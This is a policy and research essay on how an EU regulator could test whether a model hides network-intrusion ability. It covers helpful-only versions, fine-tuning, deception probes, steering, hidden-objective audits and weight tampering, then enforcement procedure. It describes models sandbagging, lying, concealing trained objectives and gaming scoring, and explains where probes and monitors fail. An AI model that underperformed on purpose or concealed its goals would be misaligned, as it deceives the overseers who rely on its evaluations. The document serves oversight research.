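A helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse harmful requests, is often a better place to start than fine-tuning. The regulator can test it without first collecting demonstrations or running any training. If this version breaks into the test network, the developer cannot say that the regulator taught it to. The developer could still argue that the extra training it used to make the helpful-only version added the skill, but it would be in the best position to produce evidence of that.

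The result is less informative when fine-tuning fails to improve a model's scores, because a model can stop refusing and still perform below its ability. In the auditing game, the blue team trained models to answer harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak performed any better, and most scores dropped. Earlier studies had recovered hidden ability through fine-tuning, often with training data much closer to the tests.

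The regulator would also depend on the developer to supply a good helpful-only version. A version made from an early checkpoint, or damaged by careless training, might be less capable than the public model. The regulator could check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as ordinary programming and network administration. If the helpful-only version did noticeably worse, its failure to break into a network would be weak evidence that the public model couldn't.

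If the helpful-only version carried out a successful intrusion, the regulator would learn what the safeguards have to block. To find out whether they block it, the regulator would have to attack the public product. If those attacks failed, it could credit the safeguards only if the two versions were otherwise equally capable.

If the regulator suspects sandbagging, it should ask to fine-tune the helpful-only version of the model. Because that version has already been trained not to refuse, the regulator could use its few demonstrations to bring out the ability to break into networks.

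## What access to weights and internal activations adds

Testers who prompt or fine-tune a model judge it by what it writes. With access to the weights, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see the effect. This could help explain why the disputed model fails to break into a network, but the tools for interpreting activations are still unreliable.

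### Reading and changing the model's internal state

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer transforms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model used in several experiments below, has 80 layers, with 8,192 activations per token at each layer.

Testers often read activations with a linear probe. They collect activations from answers they have already labelled honest or dishonest, then fit a formula that estimates the probability that a new answer is dishonest:

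probability = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of their coefficients, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In the disputed case, a tester could train the probe on network tasks that the model tried to complete but failed, and on others that it failed because the tester told it to fail. A high score on the intrusion attempts would then suggest sandbagging.

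Activations can contain information missing from a model's answers. One model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) refused to acknowledge having information about the user's gender, but its activations during the refusal contained strong signals for "female". A tester limited to API access would have seen only the refusal.

Testers can also change activations while the model is working, which researchers call steering. They might subtract the average activations for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones, and add the difference at every token. If the steered model then broke into the network, the developer would struggle to argue that the tester had taught it how, because a difference derived from examples of honesty contains no instructions for an attack. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also found that steering often indicated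 substantial bias in a model's predictions where ordinary input-output tests showed little.

If the developer has kept old checkpoints, the tester can run the same intrusion test on versions from before and after safety training. If only the earlier version succeeded, that would mean the training had removed or suppressed the ability. Activations can also help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompts.

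A tester who holds a copy of the weights can rerun the same model for as long as the work takes, whereas a developer could change or replace a model being tested through an API. The tester still has to check that the copy matches the model the public uses.

### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for shallow access with more data or computing power. They chose audit questions whose answers they already knew, then trained a small neural network to act as the auditor with a limited amount of each resource. They ran every combination of resources 64 times and drew lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well. If a line connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can substitute deeper access for more queries, or the reverse.

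| | Unfairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
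| Size of the auditing network, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the unfairness task, the auditor estimates the absolute difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was fairly large. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the classifier's outputs, which even an auditor with the shallowest access can see.

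The second task resembles a problem with API testing, where a developer might recognise the regulator's prompts and answer them dishonestly. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries it made. On average, seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The raw score therefore gave the largest average gain, although the paper's introduction says that the layers near the input helped most. Together, these gains bring the auditor's score to only about 0.69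 with full access. A regulator with the weights could do much better by running the input through its own copy of the classifier and comparing the answers.

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on transcripts in which the system prompt told a language model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Giving the auditor access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Making the auditing network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

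Access also helped more with some models than with others. The auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the text of the replies alone, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which the deeper layers kept helping.

The auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. They scored worst when a model under "harm pressure" gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. Their scores on this test were 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Of the three unfamiliar kinds, this is the closest to sandbagging on a dangerous task. On unfamiliar lies, the auditors did best with token probabilities, and adding hidden layers made them slightly worse. Auditors with access to hidden layers also tended to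 score lower on unfamiliar lies when they had more training data, probably because they learned details specific to the familiar ones.

These results provide little evidence about the value of holding the weights, because the auditors never received them. Even with the deepest access, they could read activations but could not alter or fine-tune the model. Two of the three tasks also used tiny five-input classifiers trained on synthetic data, so their figures may not apply to language models. The paper's plots of the trade-offs show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. But a cleverer auditing method might get better results with the same resources.

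### Probes outside familiar conditions

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found the same weakness in probes for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 at every size on the kind of deception they were trained on. But a probe for the largest model, trained on deliberately false answers to factual questions, scored only 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers.

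The probes also became less accurate when the model's style changed. When the 27-billion-parameter model answered in eight styles, including those of a pirate and an academic, its probes did no better than chance. Training the probes on four of the styles raised their average score on the other four to 0.983. A regulator should therefore train its probes on varied examples, including the terse commands and error messages of a network intrusion.

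It is less clear what the probes were detecting. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite an instruction to lie, and the probes flagged these almost as reliably as the real lies. They may have been detecting the instruction rather than the deception. A model that sandbags because of its training might have no such instruction in its prompt. Kumar worked alone and studied only one family of models, but the probes' poor transfer between kinds of lies matches the results from Goyal and colleagues.

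In AISI's auditing game, probes gave the blue team correct evidence of sandbagging, but the team did not trust it. Taylor and colleagues report that the team trained the probes on activations recorded while the models played honest or dishonest characters. Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, received high deception scores on many tests. But the red team had taught two other models to use double negatives and to repeat the answer options, and both habits set off the probes. Another honest model looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversations. The team had no reliable way to correct for these false alarms, and it did not identify Cedar as sandbagging until it was allowed to train the models.

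The team avoided one mistake by first telling each model to underperform and checking whether its probe's deception scores rose. The scores did not rise for Oak, the other sandbagging model, so the team disregarded Oak's probe. A regulator could run the same check on the disputed model before relying on a probe's score.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse, after testing them on offensive hacking. Existing designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long, which is a problem for a regulator because the record of an intrusion attempt can run to millions of tokens. New designs handled long inputs better, but they also needed varied training data to give reliable results in other unfamiliar conditions. Google's use of probes would make it harder for a developer to claim that reading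 the activations of a large commercial model is impractical.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A probe needs a target, such as deception, but a regulator may not know what is wrong with a model. In a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal that aim. Three teams discovered the aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues report that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only an API failed. This is the clearest result in favour of deep access, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, and it involved only one model.

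*AuditBench* is a larger comparison, and its results favour prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right.

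The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue. No tool that used activations did as well. Steering the target towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator pursued these false leads. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

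Activations did help with some models. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. But it found the bias in 15 runs with a tool that wrote the opening words of the model's answers.

These results do not mean that a standard API is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues count having the model continue plain text and writing the start of its answer as black-box methods, but a commercial chat API may not allow either, so a regulator might need to demand them as grey-box access. Their investigator was also a fairly small AI model that often misused its tools, so skilled people might get more from the activations, as the human teams in the 2025 game may have done.

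### Tampering with the model

The strongest experimental case for weight-level access comes from attempts to undo safety training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that correctly answered 70% of a set of questions on hazardous biology. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and tested 65 resulting models. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which changed the model's activations or weights.

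The method that best removed the knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities lowered the model's score to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Every method that left the model generally useful could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples.

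Che and colleagues also found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. For a harder comparison, AISI supplied another prompt attack, which most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat AISI's attack on 60 models. Two of the five original prompt attacks used gradients, which an ordinary API does not provide, so many outside testers would probably have had less success with prompt attacks.

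Tampering with the weights can be a relevant test even for a closed model, although its developer could object that customers cannot do the same. An ability that tampering reveals might also be reachable through a prompt no one has found yet, but the test does not prove that such a prompt exists. Che and colleagues compare their approach to building design, where engineers plan for loads well above those they expect. A failed attack may be more useful to the developer, because if tampering cannot make the disputed model break into a network, prompts probably cannot either.

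That inference rests on small models from one family and mostly on multiple-choice questions, so it may not hold for a large model attempting a long intrusion. It also depends on how well the testers tamper with the model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected attacks, defences and tests in one toolkit, which could help regulators agree on a minimum standard.

### Theft and trade secrets

Developers object to weight-level access mainly because someone could steal the weights. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so they fit on a portable drive. EU law binds the Commission's experts to confidentiality, but that would not stop a thief from hacking into an expert's computer.

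The other main objection concerns trade secrets. Activations can reveal details of the model's design, since the number of values at each layer shows how wide the model is.

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and suggest precautions used in other industries, such as screening staff, escorting visitors and giving testers temporary accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Weights are more dangerous to share than most of that information, because a single stolen file could let a rival run the model. But the risk of theft is a much stronger argument against giving the regulator a copy than against letting it test the model where the weights are already stored.

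The simplest remedy is to test on the developer's premises. The tester can then use every method without removing the weights, but has to rely on the developer's computers, and the developer may observe the work. A tester who finds a gap in the evidence after leaving also needs access again. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team and the public would have to trust those members' account of it.

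A developer could also send activations through an API. All the activations for a million-token transcript from Llama 3.3 70B would take up about 1.3 terabytes, far more than the weights. The lie-detection experiment suggests that a tester may need much less. One layer's activations for 3,000 replies, averaged over each reply, would take up about 50 megabytes.

However, the tester would have to trust that the activations came from the right model. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers of activations would be harder for a developer than changing an answer, if the tester uses a sophisticated enough probe and checks many samples. Sending only one layer protects more of the developer's secrets but makes faking easier.

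Alternatively, the tester could send the developer a program to run with access to the weights, and receive only the results. This would allow methods that the developer's API does not offer. But the developer will want to read the program first, in case it hides parts of the weights in its output, and will then learn how the test works. Limiting the amount of output would reduce the need for this check, since copying the weights of Llama 3.3 70B at one gigabyte a day would take more than four months. The tester would still have no independent proof that the developer had run the program unchanged.

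Secure hardware could provide that proof if the tester trusts the chip maker. It would also hide the tester's program from the developer and the weights from the tester. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties must still be online at the same time, so the developer could stop a test by disconnecting.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker. They let a developer prove mathematically that a result came from a particular set of weights without revealing those weights. But a proof covers only the calculation that the tester specified, so the tester could not explore the model freely. Charnock and colleagues also say such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably at scale.

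For now, a regulator that wants to depend as little as possible on the developer needs its own copy of the weights, as well as computers secure enough to store it.

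## How test results would stand up in enforcement proceedings

No court is known to have ruled on a disputed model test under the AI Act, and by early December 2026 the European Commission had not announced a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model. Predictions about how a test result would hold up therefore rest on the text of the rules, older EU case law and what testers can establish with each kind of access to a model.

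A provider does not break the law merely because its model has a dangerous ability. Article 101 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows a fine only if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules or failed to comply with the Commission's requests. If a test shows that a model can break into a company's network, the Commission still has to connect that result to something the provider did wrong, such as testing the model badly.

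### Five claims and the access they need

A regulator might make any of five claims about the model, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

| Claim | Enough | Helps | Beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | API access, if the model succeeds; otherwise fine-tuning access, with controls | Helpful-only version, hidden reasoning, activations | Staff messages about the release |
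| It had the capability at release | The released version, as a stored copy or a stable endpoint | Version records, logs from the time, old checkpoints | The current version, if the developer has changed it |
| The developer's own tests could have found it | The developer's test records, and a rerun on the released version with methods available then | Helpful-only version, interviews with the developer's testers | Attacks on the public product |
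| The deployed safeguards fail | An ordinary customer account | Classifier logs, a helpful-only version for comparison | Weights and fine-tuning, unless users can get them |
| The developer obstructed testing | The access decision, the correspondence and the Commission's record of what went wrong | The developer's server logs, a list of what its staff can access | The model's test scores |

One verified success proves that a model has a capability, so deeper access matters mainly when the model keeps failing. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where a tester misses a capability, and more time and resources to reduce false positives, where a tester overstates one. A false positive would be particularly damaging in enforcement because the developer will look for it.

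Proving that the model had the capability at release is harder. The developer may have updated the model since, and the tools around it will have improved. Suppose a model released in 2027 takes over a test network in 2029 with the help of agent software written that year. The weights already held the necessary skill in 2027, but perhaps nobody could have used it then. The regulator would have to repeat the test with tools from 2027 on the version first released to customers, which is possible only if someone has kept that version available. An unreleased version's success in the test would prove little, especially if the Commission does not apply the rules during the test phase.

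The claim about the developer's own tests is the most useful for justifying a fine, because it bears directly on negligence. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company acts at least negligently if it cannot have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive. By analogy, a provider that knew its testers had stopped while the model was still improving would struggle to claim ignorance. Internal records show what the testers tried, and a rerun shows what they would have found by continuing.

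The EU's Code of Practice gives the regulator a standard to measure those tests against. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least 10 years after the model reaches the market. Under the Code, developers' elicitation should at least match what the relevant misusers could do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that rigorous elicitation helps testers avoid underestimating a model.

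The Commission could fine a provider for withholding access even if the model later proved harmless. If the provider ignored the deadline, the Commission could prove the violation with the access decision and the deadline it set. Proving that the provider had supplied a weaker model than the public one would be harder, because the Commission would first have to show that the two differ.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. EU anti-dumping law similarly lets the Commission decide on the "facts available" if a company withholds information. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains such a rule for AI models, so the Commission cannot assume that a model is dangerous just because its provider refused access.

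### A worked dispute

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer reports that its model solved 8% of 200 network intrusion tasks. The AI Office runs the same tasks in three ways, with its own agent software:

- through the public API, where the model solves 9%;
- on a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, where it solves 20%;
- on the same version after fine-tuning on five worked examples from other networks, where it solves 45%.

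Scores vary from run to run. A measured 9% on 200 tasks is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 14%, so the first result is consistent with the developer's 8%, but the other two are not.

The 9% figure suggests that the developer ran the test it described and reported the result accurately. The developer's best reply is to accept the figure and argue that it describes the product people can use. But the model completed 18 intrusions with every safeguard on. If the developer had told the AI Office that its safeguards block such attacks, those intrusions would contradict that claim.

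The model solved 40 tasks (20%) without safeguards and 18 through the API. If those 18 are among the 40, the safeguards prevented the model from solving the other 22, more than half of the tasks it could do. This is the regulator's best evidence that the developer's own tests could have found more, because the developer could have switched off its classifiers. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and should check whether refusals have artificially lowered the score.

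The developer could argue that the regulator tested a different model, because the helpful-only version was never sold. This argument is weak if the developer has signed the Code, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, because the Code's definition of "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards. A developer that has not signed could argue that the definition does not bind it. The Commission would then have to rely on the Act itself, which requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art.

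A better reply is that the regulator used better tools. The regulator can check this by also running the developer's agent software on the version without safeguards. Suppose that the score is 12%:

| | Developer's tools | Regulator's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 8% | 9% |
| Safeguards off | 12% | 20% |

The regulator's tools add one point while the safeguards are on, but eight once they are off. Removing the safeguards while keeping the developer's tools adds four points. The developer could therefore fairly say that much of the gap comes from the regulator's tools. But if similar tools were available when the developer ran its tests, the Code's requirement to match the skill of likely attackers counts against it.

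The 45% result supports the narrowest conclusion, that someone who can train this model can get it to solve almost half the tasks. The developer will say that the regulator taught the model to hack. The regulator would need controls, such as training a weaker model on the same five examples, to show that the training mostly revealed an existing ability.

The developer's other reply is that no real user could do this, because it does not sell fine-tuning or publish the weights. That is a good answer to the claim that the deployed safeguards fail, but a weaker one to the claim about the developer's own tests, because the Code lists fine-tuning as an elicitation technique and calls for developers to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks. A thief could also train a stolen model. The Code's security rules describe a group of outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals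 with several months and up to €1 million. Training on five examples should cost far less than that, but the group would have to steal the weights first.

The Commission may not need the 45% result from fine-tuning, depending on what the developer promised. Signatories of the Code normally define measurable risk levels in advance and add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. If this developer's framework called for extra protection once a model solved 15% of the tasks, the 20% result would be enough. The Commission could then leave the fine-tuning result out of its main argument and avoid the dispute over whether fine-tuning taught the model to solve the tasks. If the threshold were 30%, the case would depend on the 45% result unless the safety margin was at least 10 points.

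### How access limits confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose four audit grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that indicate how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what a tester receives.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API to several versions, hidden reasoning, classifiers on or off | A three-week test found no reliable help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment |
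| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, removal of all safeguards, samples of test logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed computing records | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties |
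| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues wrote these levels mostly for favourable findings, such as a conclusion that a company manages its risks well, but they accept that an auditor could also be highly confident that safeguards are poor. A regulator needs the second kind of finding. With AAL-1 access, it can prove that a model has a capability or that a safeguard can be broken, because once testers have verified that they elicited the capability or broke the safeguard, the result holds even if the company has hidden something else.

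The other claims need a higher level of assurance. Auditors at AAL-2 compare the tested model with the deployed one and repeat a sample of the developer's internal tests. This is close to what the Commission would need to show that the developer could have found the ability. These auditors can also detect a developer that reported only its favourable results, but they assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them. The Commission would need something nearer to AAL-3 to support an allegation that a developer secretly trained its model to fail or keeps a stronger version that it denies having.

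An access order under Article 92 would not by itself meet AAL-3, even if it included the weights. The order covers one model for a stated purpose, while AAL-3 also requires years of monitoring and the power to examine any part of the company. Brundage and colleagues did not yet consider the two highest levels feasible. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that.

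The same limits apply to the developer's defence. If the developer answers the 45% figure with a three-week outside test that found nothing, the Commission can reply that an audit at that level misses abilities that need skilled elicitation.

### From interim measures to a fine

The European Commission can investigate before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5 of its implementing regulation also lets it order interim measures before that point, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission also needs a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach before the provider has fully answered it.

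In the worked dispute, the 45% figure would be a poor basis for interim measures because it shows a danger but not a breach. The 18 intrusions through the public API would be a better basis if the provider had claimed that its safeguards stopped such intrusions. Article 5 sets no time limit on interim measures, and read literally, it allows them only before proceedings open. A provider might also challenge the legal basis for interim measures, since Article 101 of the Act authorises "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a temporary sales ban is hard to describe as either.

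Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Article 7 allows at least 21 days for a written reply, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Because 21 days include only 15 weekdays, fewer than the Code's 20 business days for a model evaluation, a provider that wanted to repeat the fine-tuning experiment would have good grounds to request an extension.

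The provider's reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. CMS had already noted the 50-page limit in the March draft. Annexes such as test logs and code do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length, but the provider has to make its argument within the 50 pages. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing.

Under Article 8, the provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. The provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file unredacted, but may not share it with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

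This arrangement keeps much of the evidence from the provider's own engineers, who know the model best. The outside technical experts cannot be the provider's employees, but Article 8 does not bar firms that have worked for it under contract. An evaluator such as Apollo Research could therefore advise OpenAI, but its contracts with OpenAI might count against it if the Commission wanted to appoint it. The experts have one week after receiving access to ask for a version of a document that they can show the provider. The Commission grants the request only if the provider cannot defend itself properly without that version.

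If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 requires it to close the case by a decision. It can reopen the case if that decision was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. A developer that won because of the 9% result could face new proceedings if the Commission later learned that it had concealed earlier tests showing 40%.

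Under Article 10, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for information or access or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a case about the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft rules from October 2026 would set a similar five-year limit, which six kinds of investigative step could restart within the same ten-year cap. Once a fine is final, Article 11 gives the Commission five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

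The Commission's power to fine a provider may outlast the evidence it needs. Suppose a provider releases a model in March 2027 and corrects its inadequate testing in March 2028. If the limitation period restarts enough times, the Commission could impose a fine until March 2038, but the Code requires the provider to keep its description of the tests only until March 2037. The Code's retention rule does not cover the model's weights. If the provider deletes the released version after a few years, the Commission may still be able to prove that the tests were inadequate, but it may be unable to show what better tests would have found.

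### A test without the developer's logs

If the Commission has made the provider disable logging, the provider has no record of its own to check against a later finding that its model succeeded in 45% of intrusion attempts. It cannot tell whether a tester gave the model a hint, whether the scoring program counted a partial intrusion as a success, or whether the 45% came from the best of several runs. Rerunning the prompts could confirm the approximate success rate, but not what happened in a particular attempt, because a model's answers vary.

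The provider would have a stronger complaint if the Commission kept records of only the successful attempts. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), the Court of Justice held that a company that was refused access to a document in its favour needs to show only that the document could have been useful to its defence. Records of the 110 tasks that the fine-tuned model failed could be useful because they might show that the model succeeded only on networks resembling the five training examples.

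The Commission could reduce the problem by recording every prompt, answer, setting and error itself. At the end of each day, it could send the provider a hash of the log, which would reveal nothing about the test. The provider's outside experts could then use the hashes to check whether the log in the case file had been changed since.

A hash cannot show that the Commission's log was complete to begin with. To allow that check, the provider could keep counting requests and tokens without storing their content. If it counted 60,000 requests and the Commission's log contained 45,000, the Commission would have to explain the difference. In the Hugging Face investigation, a separate message board similarly exposed gaps in the transcripts.

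Article 2 supports a compromise in which the provider logs only the number of the Commission's queries, because it lets the Commission disable logging only as far as the evaluation requires. That count would reveal how much the Commission tested but not what it asked. A provider could also argue that it needs some monitoring for safety, since models without safeguards might attack outside systems during the test. The provider would find it harder to object to losing the content of the logs. Signatories of the Code already promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, although those evaluators, unlike the Commission, cannot fine them.

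### Showing the developer the test

The provider will also want to see the tasks. Some may be impossible, be scored incorrectly, or have appeared online with their solutions before the model was trained, and any of these flaws could change the score. But a provider that has the tasks can train its next model on them, and that model's score would then be weak evidence of its real ability.

Under Article 8, anyone who obtains documents from the file may use them only for that case and related proceedings, so training on them would be illegal, though hard to detect. Test designers sometimes put a canary string in their files, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the files out of training data. The Code expects signatories to respect these strings, but a dishonest developer could delete the string and train on the tasks anyway.

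The main solution under the regulation would be to let outside experts examine all 200 tasks, if necessary at the Commission's premises, and report faults without giving the tasks to the provider. This should work for a broken scoring program, which any competent expert can recognise. It works less well when the objection depends on information about the model that only the provider has, for example that one task closely resembles an exercise from its training data. The experts would then have to ask the provider about the exercise without describing the task.

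The Commission might also try to withhold the tasks from the experts, because Article 8 excludes its internal documents from the file. If it had appointed members of the scientific panel as testers, it could add that the panel's internal documents are excluded too. The provider would reply that the testers were acting as appointed experts and that the tasks are the basis of the accusation. Competition practice supports the provider's position. Under the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file, companies can see the results of a study commissioned for their case, and its terms of reference and methodology.

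A partial disclosure might satisfy both sides. After the test, the Commission could draw 40 of the 200 tasks at random and release them to the provider in full, with the logs. If the model solved 45% of all the tasks, it would normally solve between about 30% and 60% of the sample. The provider's engineers could check those tasks in detail while the outside experts checked the rest, and the 160 undisclosed tasks would remain usable. The provider might object that a fault could lie in the tasks it had not seen. If its experts found serious errors in the sample, the Commission would probably have to release more tasks or drop the result.

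The Commission would find it awkward to refuse all disclosure, because the Code calls on providers to make their own evaluations reproducible, for instance by securely sharing data, code and elicitation methods with the AI Office. A provider could fairly argue that the evidence against it should meet the same standard.

### Review by the EU courts

The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon's *Recital 169*. A provider could therefore challenge an order for access, an interim measure or a fine. It would start in the General Court and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that challenges one risks a larger one.

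The AI Act sets no standard for technical evidence, but the courts have one from merger control. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic assessments, but required judges to check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and supports the conclusion. The courts would probably apply a similar standard to a model evaluation.

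In the worked dispute, a decision that cited only the 45% would be vulnerable because it would omit the 9% from the public product and the possibility that training had taught the skill. It would be much safer to set out all three results and rely mainly on the 20%. That result would show that the developer could have found a substantially greater ability by switching off its own safeguards, and it would not depend on what five training examples had taught the model.

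The judges could also appoint their own expert to repeat the test. The expert would need the version the Commission tested, which the provider might have deleted by then. The Commission could guard against this by asking for a sealed copy of the weights during the evaluation, though it would have to justify the request and store the copy securely.
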